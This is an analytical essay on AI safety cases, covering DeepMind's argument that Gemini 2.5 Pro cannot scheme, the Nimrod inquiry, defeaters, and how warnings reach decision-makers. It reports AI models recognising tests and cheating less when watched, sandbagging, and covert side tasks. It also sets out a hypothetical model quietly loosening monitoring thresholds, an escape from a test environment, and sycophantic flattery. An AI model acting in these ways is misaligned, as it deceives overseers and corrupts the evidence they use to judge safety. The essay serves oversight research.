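DeepMind set only an informal limit on the argument, which was meant to hold for Gemini 2.5 Pro's immediate successors within four months. It named no measurable change that would invalidate the argument sooner. The argument relied on the models lacking the ability to plan and to understand their circumstances. DeepMind would be trying to improve both abilities during that time, because they make models more useful.

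The reviewers' most important objection was to the first branch's premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. They offered two counterexamples. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, losing the firm over $460 million. In both cases, people with privileged access made a change without needing to hide it, and the ordinary controls failed to stop it.

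Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' threshold of $1 billion, so CrowdStrike is the better example. The premise still fails if DeepMind replies that both incidents were accidents and its argument was about deliberate harm. A misaligned model with the same access could submit the same kind of faulty change on purpose, and reviewers who miss an honest mistake would probably also miss a deliberate fault disguised as one.

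The reviewers also described routes to severe harm that would not require stealth or situational awareness. In one, a researcher tests a model in a badly isolated environment with powerful credentials and an open internet connection, and the model takes valuable internal data and establishes itself outside. The model would need hacking skill and long-range planning, while the other two abilities would help but not be necessary. OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment into Hugging Face's systems in a way similar enough to show that this route is realistic.

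The test results were weaker evidence than a reader might expect from the number of tests. Nine of the eleven situational awareness evaluations depended on whether the model realised that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task, so Barrett and colleagues concluded that there were really about three distinct tests. A model could also fail the evaluations because it was bad at using tools, or because it understood its situation but did not act on it.

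The reviewers gave substantial weight to the stealth evaluations that tested covering tracks and evading a monitor. They gave less to a long strategic task, because a model that planned poorly would fail it whether or not it was stealthy. They thought the remaining two counted slightly against DeepMind; in one, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection. Overall, they judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on these particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in deployment.

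Better tests would not have solved the whole problem. Barrett and colleagues note that systems capable of severe harm typically have to meet failure probabilities of around one in a billion, and that no known method can demonstrate this by observing behaviour alone. This is because passing *n* independent tests without a failure gives 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A thousand clean tests therefore rule out failure rates above 0.3%, but ruling out rates above one in a billion would take about three billion clean tests that are representative of real use.

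DeepMind presented its case as an inability argument, but the employee analogy makes it partly a safeguards argument, because how much stealth a model needs depends on how closely people watch it. DeepMind did not describe that oversight in any detail, and it noted that a company might watch its models less closely than its staff because close oversight is expensive. It still expected the case to hold in the near future, but did not explain why the risk raised by such doubts was acceptable.

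The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the argument to decide on deployment or had published it as research. Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card cites the argument, but that does not settle the question. The reviewers applied the standard for a deployment decision. In DeepMind's defence, some of the gaps would matter much less in a research paper, but the counter-example to the employee premise weakens the argument in either role.

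### Leaving out how the system was built

Almost all of DeepMind's evidence came from testing a finished model. Feakins and colleagues object to this practice in AI safety cases generally. They sketched what evidence from a system's whole life might look like for two hazards: a model that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a model that only appears to share its developer's aims. For each hazard, the developer would have to show what it did during development, at deployment and afterwards.

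Safety engineers first try to eliminate a hazard. If they cannot, they make it less likely or less harmful, and someone with the authority then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. In the case of the weapons hazard, a model learns about dangerous materials from its training data, and the developer cannot remove all of this information because there is so much data. The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but that training is imperfect, so the developer adds further safeguards. Training the model to refuse may also make it more inclined to flatter its users. Whoever is responsible for the risk then has to accept these problems or pay for more work, and the developer records the decision.

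By this standard, DeepMind would also have had to explain what in Gemini's training might give a model hidden aims, and what it had done to prevent this. Such evidence is valuable because it does not depend on how the finished model behaves in a test. If a developer discovers that its training rewarded deception, for example, it has reason for concern even if the model passes every evaluation.

The comparison with engineering has limits, however. Aircraft engineers can calculate how a stronger wing will affect safety, but AI developers know much less about how a training decision affects a model's aims. A developer could document every decision carefully and still learn little about the result. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many of engineering's quantitative methods to struggle with AI systems.

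OpenAI's proposal to require safety documentation before each frontier reinforcement learning run would provide part of what is missing. But Feakins and colleagues would probably want more than a separate document for each stage. They criticise a similar suggestion for a safety case covering only a model's initial training, arguing that the stages of development affect one another and must be assessed together.

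They also warn that AI developers could fall into "paper safety", producing documents that merely confirm that their systems are safe. The best-known example comes from the Royal Air Force.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely overflowed during the refuelling and reached a very hot pipe. Design changes that the manufacturers made between about 1969 and 1989 had created this danger.

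Britain had required safety cases for military aircraft since 2002. BAE Systems, which had absorbed the original manufacturer, did most of the work on the Nimrod's safety case. A project team at the Ministry of Defence completed it, and the defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009) three years after the crash.

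Haddon-Cave reported that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot pipe, was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that the work was complete and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. QinetiQ's representatives approved the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports. The ministry's team later dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated the fire risk "Tolerable".

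Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who already believed the aircraft was safe treated the safety case as paperwork and paid little attention to contrary evidence. That evidence included a burst hot-air duct on another Nimrod in November 2004, which he thought they should have treated as a warning.

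The procedure had listed the fatal hazard, H73. The failure came at the next step, when someone had to assess it properly and explain why it was acceptable. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified and dealt with the fire risk and prevented the loss of XV230. BAE Systems' *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009) accepted full responsibility for the company's failings in the safety review and apologised for them.

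By then Haddon-Cave thought the problem went well beyond one aircraft. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he described military safety cases as typically long, obscure and written by consultants who might never have seen the equipment. The engineers at the Nimrod's home base had played no part in writing theirs, and few even knew it existed. He also complained that writers of safety cases set out to argue that a system was safe instead of asking why it might not be, so they tended to find what they expected. Even so, he called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly.

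AI developers can take reassurance from their previous models, even without a record like 30 years of successful flights. If the last five releases caused no disaster, developers can easily assume that the sixth is safe too, even though it can do things that the others could not.

### Whether writing a safety case distorts judgement

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks writing a safety case encourages this mistake. In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), he argued that asking researchers to write one gives them the job of arguing that a model is safe. He expects the effect to be worse at AI companies, because a company would very likely go ahead even if its staff could not write a good case, and would press them to make it look as good as possible.

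Greenblatt would prefer companies to publish risk reports that collect the strongest evidence on both sides, including incidents, broken commitments, employees' views, and risks that the company cannot rule out. The reports would not have to conclude how large the risk is. A commenter on the forum version of the post added that a risk report can be published without a new model, whereas safety cases will probably accompany releases.

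Greenblatt considers an objection based on the burden of proof. If companies only have to report evidence, and they control which evidence anyone looks for, the public may hear that there is no compelling evidence of danger, which sounds like permission to continue. If companies instead have to write a safety case and cannot, the public hears that they cannot show their model is safe, which sounds like a reason to stop.

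He agrees that developers should have the burden of proof. But he predicts they would respond with bad safety cases, and that pointing out the flaws would not be enough to stop them. He therefore suggests that a developer might include a safety case in its risk report, where others could criticise it. He also suggests that the developer should say openly when it can no longer make a convincing case.

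One reader replied that the document's name would make little difference, since researchers reluctant to write about extreme dangers in a safety case would be just as reluctant in a risk report. This doubt has a precedent. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases" so that people would concentrate on managing risk and stop assuming safety. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence considered the idea and rejected it.

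Feakins and colleagues instead reply that Greenblatt has described paper safety, and that a proper safety case already requires developers to gather evidence of risk throughout development. This is a fair description of good practice, but companies under commercial pressure may not follow it. The Nimrod disaster shows that Greenblatt's worry is realistic, although a single case cannot show that risk reports would have done better.

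Changing who writes the argument may help more than changing its title. Barrett and colleagues began by assuming the system was unsafe and wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments that DeepMind had not established its conclusion. One concerned missing evidence about the organisation itself. A developer could have some of its own staff write counter-cases before it decides on a deployment, provided it lets them do the job seriously.

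### When models produce the evidence

AI models now do part of the testing that goes into these arguments, as they did in OpenAI's red-teaming and monitoring of Astra. This allows much more testing, but the argument then also assumes that those models did the testing well.

Barrett and colleagues describe how a misaligned model could exploit this. If it helped write the software that a company uses to test or monitor its models, it could slightly loosen a scoring threshold or make a security scanner skip certain files. A human reviewer might well approve such a small change. Months later, a more capable model would pass the weakened test, and the company would put the result in its safety case. The reviewers rated the plausibility of this sort of sabotage as low to moderate, but rising.

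Even if no model is misaligned, a company may also end up with fewer people who can judge its safety evidence. As models do more of the work well, people check it less and gradually lose the understanding they would need to notice a mistake, though the evidence may look as good as before. The reviewers considered this highly plausible unless a company has strong oversight.

A safety case that relies on such evidence therefore needs the further claim that the model doing the testing is competent and reports what it finds. The developer can support this claim by planting known problems and counting how many the model catches. OpenAI did something similar when it tested Astra for sandbagging, and learned that the first layer of its monitoring missed almost every case. If the company had known only that the monitor raised few alarms, it might have been much more reassured.

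The developer also has to consider whether its checks are independent. If two checkers each miss 10% of problems and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of problems will get past both. If the second checker is a copy of the first, it may miss exactly the same problems, and 10% will still get through. A different model helps only to the extent that it misses different problems, and two models trained on similar data may miss the same ones. Using a third model to check the first two raises the same questions about the third, so at some point people have to check the work themselves.

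Clymer and colleagues' fourth category of argument, deference, addresses what might happen when people can no longer judge a system's safety themselves. The developer instead relies on the judgement of AI advisers that it has reason to consider credible. The whole case then depends on whether the advisers are trustworthy, and claims of trustworthiness are the hardest to establish by testing.

Models can also write the safety case itself, quickly and at great length. Even when people wrote every page, QinetiQ's staff approved reports they had not read. Models could write counter-cases just as easily, so challenging an argument like DeepMind's would take less work than it took six reviewers, who spent three months on it part-time. But someone would still have to read both arguments and decide which was right.

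## What a warning does to the argument

A reviewer who receives a warning has to work out which part of the safety argument it affects. Philosophers call a reason to doubt an argument a defeater, and John Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning* (1987), distinguished two kinds. Suppose someone believes an object is red because it looks red. If a reliable friend says the object is white, the viewer has a rebutting defeater, a reason to think the belief is false. If the viewer instead learns that a red lamp is shining on the object, that is an undercutting defeater. White objects also look red under a red lamp, so the object's appearance is no longer a reason to believe it is red, although it may still be red.

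Safety engineers use the same distinction and sometimes add a third kind. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) lists undermining defeaters, which are reasons to think that the evidence itself is unreliable. Suppose a developer claims that its model will not misuse its access to company systems, and the evidence is 1,000 trials without any misuse. A warning could affect this argument in three ways:

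| Kind of defeater | What it challenges | Example | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | A monitor catches the model using a stolen password in real work | Change the system or make a narrower claim |
| Undermining | The evidence | The logs show that staff ran the trials on an older model | Repeat the trials on the right model |
| Undercutting | The link between the evidence and the claim | The model recognised the trials as tests | Find a different kind of evidence |

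Repeating the trials helps if the wrong model was tested, but not if the model can recognise tests, because a model that recognised the first 1,000 trials as tests would probably recognise 1,000 more.

Undermining and undercutting defeaters need not include any sign that the system is dangerous, which makes them easy to dismiss. But if the developer has the burden of proof, losing the reason to believe that a system is safe is enough to stop a release. The Challenger engineers' warning was partly of this kind. No shuttle had flown with O-rings as cold as the engineers expected them to be at this launch, so the earlier flights were weak evidence about it. The engineers could make that objection without showing that the joint would fail.

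### What happens to a case after someone raises a doubt

The computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby built defeaters into a method for writing and reviewing safety cases, and Barrett and colleagues later used this method on DeepMind's scheming argument. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) sets a standard it calls indefeasibility, which requires the writer to search for doubts and deal with each one until no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Rushby (2017) illustrated the standard with Alice, who reads the time from a clock without considering that it might be faulty. She may be right about the time, but she should have looked for evidence that the clock was working.

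*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how a reviewer attaches a doubt to a particular claim, piece of evidence or step in the reasoning. The affected claim and every claim that depends on it, up to the top of the case, immediately count as unsupported, but not as false. For example, the CrowdStrike outage was a rebutting defeater for DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind's top claim then lost its support, but Gemini 2.5 Pro may still have been unable to cause severe harm.

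Someone then investigates the doubt. If it is correct, the developer must change the argument and possibly the system. If it is a false alarm, the reviewer records why in the case, for later reviewers who have the same worry. *Defeater Cards* (2026) argues that this record matters most when a reviewer dismisses a defeater, because others can then check the reasoning. It also warns against "confidence-inflating" defeaters, which are presumably weak objections that a writer includes because they are easy to answer.

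The developer can also accept a doubt without removing it, which makes it a residual doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby allow this only if the developer can show that the risk of being wrong about the doubt, given its worst consequences, is below a set threshold. Small doubts also add up. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of warnings from a program that checks software, where "10 might be OK, but not 100." If each accepted doubt independently had a 0.1% chance of concealing a serious fault, the chance that at least one did would be about 1% for ten doubts and nearly 10% for a hundred.

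AI developers already release models despite known doubts about their safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, disclosed an inconclusive test of whether the model could run influence campaigns. It also reported that the model was unusually good at completing covert side tasks without detection, which Anthropic took as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. Anthropic had raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, but still released the model. Disclosing these doubts lets outsiders examine them, but because Anthropic describes the risk in words rather than numbers, they can't add the doubts together and compare the total with a limit.

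### Models that notice they are being tested

Many safety arguments for AI models assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in real use. If the model recognises the test and behaves differently, good results no longer support the argument. Apollo Research (2025) found early evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet can recognise tests. When Apollo showed the model a transcript of one of its evaluations and asked what the conversation was for, the model almost always answered correctly that it was a test of alignment.

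Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured this ability in twelve models. They collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model a few closed questions about which kind it was reading. A model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model in DeepMind's argument, tied for the lowest score, which was still well above guessing.

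Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what models notice without prompting, since a model that cannot recognise a test when asked probably won't do so spontaneously. They also assume the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested. Even a model that notices a test may not act on it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, in which reasoning models that remarked on being tested behaved much as they did otherwise. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

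How often models mention being tested also varies. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reported that, under every condition, 11 of 15 models treated the interaction as a test in fewer than 5% of their reasoning traces. This is reassuring only about what the models wrote down. Anthropic has described the rate at which its model Mythos 5 recognises tests as "significant, and not always verbalized."

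Newer models give more reason for concern. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum writer peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same sentence, the cheating rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on one task, and peralice called the results very tentative. If the pattern holds more widely, though, a developer who ran an obvious test would see about a fifth of the cheating that happens otherwise.

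Anthropic looked for the same problem inside the model. In 43% of its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, the version with looser safeguards, it found signs that the model was internally treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. Another forum writer, cheema (2026), objected in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic's system card gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. The estimate matters because a model that becomes slightly more polite during tests poses a much smaller problem than one that stops cheating during them.

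Apollo, an outside evaluator, declined to draw a conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested. In a statement quoted in gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*, Apollo said it had found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests but did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. A careless reader could mistake this for a pass. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* criticizes Anthropic for treating Apollo's lack of a result as a non-event.

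Developers can sometimes restore the link between a model's behaviour in tests and its behaviour with real users. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently when it detected a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in the test as it did with real users. This requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack. peralice used a simpler check, which is to run the same task with and without clues that it is a test and compare the results.

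### How much a warning changes the odds

An invented example shows how large the effects can be. A developer will release a system only if the chance that it is unsafe is below 3%. Before any testing, the chance is 5%. Safe systems pass the developer's tests 95% of the time, and unsafe ones pass 40% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the effect of each new piece of evidence:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

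The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the system is unsafe, divided by the probability of seeing it if the system is safe. The prior odds that the system is unsafe are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42. Multiplying 1/19 by 0.42 gives odds of about 0.022, or a 2.2% chance that the system is unsafe. In other words, if the developer tested 10,000 such systems, 200 of the 500 unsafe ones and 9,025 of the 9,500 safe ones would pass.

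Suppose an engineer reports strange behaviour that 30% of unsafe systems and 5% of safe ones show. Unsafe systems are six times as likely to show it, so the report multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by six. Suppose instead the engineer reports that the tests could not have caught the fault. Unsafe systems would then pass as often as safe ones, so the pass would have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the chance that the system is unsafe would return to what it was before the tests.

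| What the developer knows | Odds that the system is unsafe | Chance that it is unsafe | Below the 3% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the prior | 1 to 19 | 5% | No |
| It passed | 1 to 45 | 2.2% | Yes |
| It passed, but showed the strange behaviour | 1 to 7.5 | 11.7% | No |
| It passed, but the tests could not have caught the fault | 1 to 19 | 5% | No |

Only a pass with no warning permits release. In the last row, the developer has to hold the system back even though nobody has found anything wrong with it. An undermining warning can be worse. If staff discover that they misread the results and the system failed, the likelihood ratio becomes 0.60/0.05, or 12, and the chance rises to about 39%.

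A test can also lose part of its value. Suppose an unsafe model that recognises the test passes as often as a safe one. If half of unsafe models recognise it, a pass reduces the risk only to 3.6%, which is above the limit. A pass justifies release in this example only if fewer than about 29% of unsafe models recognise the test, so a developer would need at least a rough estimate of that share.

Multiplying the odds by six after a pass assumes that, among safe systems, those that pass are as likely to trigger the warning as those that fail, and that the same holds among unsafe systems. This assumption fails if the engineer's worry came from rereading the test results, because the developer would then be counting the same evidence twice. Similarly, warnings from two engineers who read the same log should count as one. If the developer treated them as independent, it would multiply the odds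 by 36 and wrongly conclude that the chance was 44%.

The factor of six can also be too low. Some unsafe systems may pass because they conceal their behaviour, and a monitor designed to catch concealment might be much more than six times as likely to raise an alarm about an unsafe system that had passed as about a safe one. A single warning can also both raise the odds that a system is unsafe and undermine the tests it passed. If the engineer saw the strange behaviour and also realised that the tests could not detect its cause, the developer should discard the pass and multiply the original odds by six, which gives a 24% probability that the system is unsafe.

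Real developers seldom know any of these numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a closely related measure, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, but they mostly advise using it informally, because it makes a reviewer ask how likely the same evidence would be if the claim were false. Two of Barrett's colleagues tried such measures on DeepMind's evidence. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that they found the exercise helped them examine the evidence from different angles, but that the outputs were not directly useful.

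### Why every finding has to count

The 2.2% in the example is the right answer for someone who knows only that the system passed, so a developer that also knows about the strange behaviour can't use that figure. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap stated the general rule that anyone who applies probability to a real question has to take into account all the evidence they have. The rule is needed because a new fact can completely reverse a judgement of probability, whereas a new true premise can never make a valid mathematical proof invalid.

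As a result, a case for deployment can mislead its readers even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose the developer runs 20 independent tests of the kind described above, and the system passes eight and fails twelve, which is typical for an unsafe system. The developer then accurately describes the eight passes and leaves out the failures. A reader who combines the eight passes will put the chance that the system is unsafe at about one in 19,000, while one who also knows about the twelve failures will be almost certain that it is.

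Omissions do not have to be deliberate or favour the product. Thiokol's engineers left the undamaged flights out of their comparison, which weakened their own warning about the cold. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that omissions can also result from a common method of scoring safety cases, which multiplies the confidence in each part. If two necessary parts each have 90% confidence, the score is 81%, and deleting one of them raises it to 90%. The shortened argument no longer establishes its conclusion, so a reviewer has to check the logic before considering the score.

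Good gave a practical reason for Carnap's rule in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). He proved that looking at free evidence before a decision never makes the expected outcome worse, and improves it if the evidence might change the decision. The 3% limit in the example is right if releasing an unsafe system causes a loss of 100 units and holding back any system causes a loss of 3. With these figures, the expected loss is 2.17 units per system if the developer releases every system that passes. If it also checks for the strange behaviour and holds back the systems that show it, the expected loss falls to 1.68. Provided that staff would have felt free to report a problem, the systems that pass without a warning are also somewhat safer than average, with 1.6% of them unsafe.

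Good's proof does not oblige a developer to run every test it can think of, because tests take money and time. But when a developer has already received a warning, the work behind it has been done, and reading it takes very little effort. The rule also concerns the evidence the deciders use, so a developer can keep details that would help attackers out of the public version. But outsiders who suspect that a developer publishes only favourable results learn only that it found eight passes to publish, which it could easily have done with an unsafe system.

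### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had all the relevant evidence when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, but still made the wrong decision. The update made the model sycophantic, or overly agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company acknowledged that this could be dangerous for people with mental health problems or an emotional dependence on the model. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

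OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of the model's answers. The company thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before launch, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, had experts talk to the model, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions. The evaluations generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new model. But some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

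OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers." It launched the update, which was an override, meaning a decision to go ahead despite a warning the deciders knew about. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday there were clear problems with the model's behavior, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

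The likelihood ratio explains why the good results should have carried little weight. None of the evaluations OpenAI used for deployment decisions tested for sycophancy, so a sycophantic model would have done about as well on them as any other. The A/B test was even weaker evidence, because users tend to like a model that agrees with them, and their approval was therefore at least as likely if the model was sycophantic. The test also counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI had just trained the model to do well on that kind of feedback. OpenAI should therefore have expected favourable results whether or not the update was an improvement. Setting these results aside leaves the testers' unease and a risk that OpenAI's staff had been discussing for some time.

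This was harder than it looks in hindsight. The testers' complaint was vague, and OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in the previous year. If testers had felt uneasy about all of them, their unease about this one would have meant little. OpenAI has not published how often testers felt uneasy about an update, so outsiders cannot estimate how strong the warning was. But nobody needed that number to notice that the A/B test could not detect a model that pleased people too much.

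OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and changed its rules. Its safety evaluations had blocked launches mostly over harm by malicious users, and it had used its tests for other misbehaviour more to track progress. It promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy to its deployment process, planned to let some users try certain updates early, and said it would give more weight to experts' hands-on testing. The new tests fill one gap in the evidence, while the rule about qualitative impressions is more general and leaves open how strong an impression has to be to block a launch.

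### Why not every warning can stop a release

Warnings are common at a large AI company, and many of them are wrong. Suppose a developer has 20 independent sources of warnings, such as monitors, test suites and teams, and each raises a false alarm on 5% of safe systems. Then 64% of safe systems will trigger at least one false alarm. With 100 sources the figure is over 99%, so a rule that any warning blocks release would stop practically every system.

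Such a rule could also make people less safe. When OpenAI replayed its staff's coding tasks, its monitor raised serious flags for Astra, but more than twice as many for the older model. If one flag were enough to stop a release, OpenAI would have had to keep using the worse model. The rule would give every nervous employee a veto, so managers would have a reason to discourage people from voicing half-formed doubts. Reviewers who spend their days clearing false alarms may also miss a real one. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to search hard for defeaters, but they also worry about excessive caution that leads to "the rejection of good systems."

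These are good reasons to reject a blanket rule, but they do not justify ignoring a warning on the grounds that most warnings are false. In the invented example, about 511 of the 9,225 systems that pass also show the strange behaviour, and 451 of those are safe. The warning is wrong 88% of the time, but the 12% chance that a system with the warning is unsafe is still about four times the developer's limit. Whether a false-alarm rate is tolerable depends on how much harm a real fault would cause.

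The developer can also hold a system back while it investigates, which is usually a much smaller loss than abandoning it. Suppose an independent investigation finds the fault in 90% of unsafe systems and clears 90% of safe ones. It would clear about 412 of the 511 systems, of which six would be unsafe. The risk for a cleared system is about 1.5%, lower than before anyone raised the warning, and the developer can release it. The drawback of this policy is that about 45 safe systems would still be held back.

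Assurance 2.0 is stricter than this calculation in one respect, because a single unanswered doubt leaves the whole case unsupported. The objection to blanket rules would apply to it too if reviewers had to investigate every passing worry from the beginning. In practice, they can answer a recurring false alarm once and reuse the explanation, and they can accept a class of trivial doubts together if the combined risk is small enough. They should also record which past warnings proved correct, so that they can judge how much weight to give the next one.

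A developer with strong evidence can also receive more warnings and still release its system. In the example, the tests leave the risk at 2.2%, and any warning at least 1.4 times as likely with an unsafe system as with a safe one would push the risk over the limit and block release. If the tests caught 95% of unsafe systems instead of 60%, a pass would reduce the risk to 0.3%. The engineer's report of strange behaviour would then raise it only to 1.6%, and the developer could release the system while investigating the cause.

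## How findings and warnings reach the people who decide

A warning can stop a release only if it reaches someone with the authority to stop it. On the night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers objected to launching, but NASA's managers at Marshall did not pass the objections up. The Rogers Commission found that the officials who made the final decision did not know that Thiokol had first advised against launching, or that its engineers still objected after their managers reversed the advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, had regarded the question as settled at his level.

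This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. If a warning has to pass through four people, and each passes it on intact 80% of the time, it reaches the top intact only 41% of the time (0.8^4). With a second, independent route of the same length, the chance that at least one intact version arrives would rise to 65%. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have more than one route. A simple case for comparing them is that of an engineer who notices, shortly before a launch, that the tests left out a configuration that customers will use.

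### From the engineer to the signature at Anthropic

Findings and warnings reach Anthropic's decision-makers mainly through its risk report, which the company publishes every three to six months. Internal experts assess the risks and write a draft. The company then asks staff for feedback, especially on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The drafters may revise the report in response, but they do not have to.

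Even if they disagree with her, the feedback goes with the report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and how to proceed with development and deployment. They then send their decision, the report and the feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This makes it hard for a middle manager to keep an objection from the executives, or for the executives to keep it from the board, although whoever compiles the feedback could still weaken the objection by summarising it.

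Many colleagues can also check the final report. Anthropic shares it unredacted with at least 200 employees, and shares a minimally redacted version with all staff who have regular clearance. If the report wrongly claims that the tests covered every important configuration, the engineer and anyone else who knows of an untested one can see the mistake.

The weak point of this route is timing, because risk reports do not come out with each launch. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but its policy prescribes the feedback procedure only for risk reports. If the company starts using a powerful model internally between two reports, the next report has to discuss whether that decision still looks reasonable. By then the model may have been in use for months. The engineer could go straight to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves relevant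 deployment decisions, but no rule requires the officer to answer her objection or attach it to the approval.

She can also report noncompliance, anonymously if she wishes. She can choose between at least two recipients, the Responsible Scaling Officer and an executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, a board member must be among the recipients. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, record its findings and protect her from retaliation. The board hears about all such reports every quarter, including those Anthropic could not substantiate, and promptly about any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk.

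However, this channel covers only breaches of the policy, and a launch can be dangerous without breaching it. If nothing required Anthropic to test the missing configuration, the engineer has no breach to report. The policy's loose wording also makes reporting harder, because the person who made a "strong argument" may still consider it strong despite a gap in it. Anonymity may not protect her much if only five people knew which configurations the team had tested.

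### The Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI

At OpenAI, the engineer's finding should go into the Capabilities Report, which gives the Safety Advisory Group the test results and any observations that affect how to interpret them. A second report, on safeguards, has to include notable limitations of its own evidence. The people compiling each report decide whether a finding is important enough to include.

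The group then makes a recommendation to the chief executive, or someone the chief executive has designated, who makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports, and the board can reverse the decision.

OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms and chooses whether to reappoint them. The chair makes the group's decisions. The leadership can also decide without the group, which, in the framework's wording, cannot "filibuster". A company sometimes needs to act before a committee can meet, for example to withdraw a model that is causing harm, but the rule applies equally to launching a model.

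OpenAI's staff see less than Anthropic's by default. They can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information, but they first have to suspect that something is worth requesting. They can also raise concerns about violations of the framework or how the company is implementing it. This channel is a little broader than Anthropic's, which is for noncompliance.

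Employees can also report incidents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists escalation by employees as one way the company detects them, alongside automated monitoring, user feedback and notices from regulators or the press. Staff then follow a response plan to judge whether the event is an AI safety incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. A company that receives thousands of signals needs this kind of triage, but it works better for events that have happened than for concerns about what might happen. The engineer's concern may not qualify as an incident, because nothing has yet gone wrong with the untested configuration.

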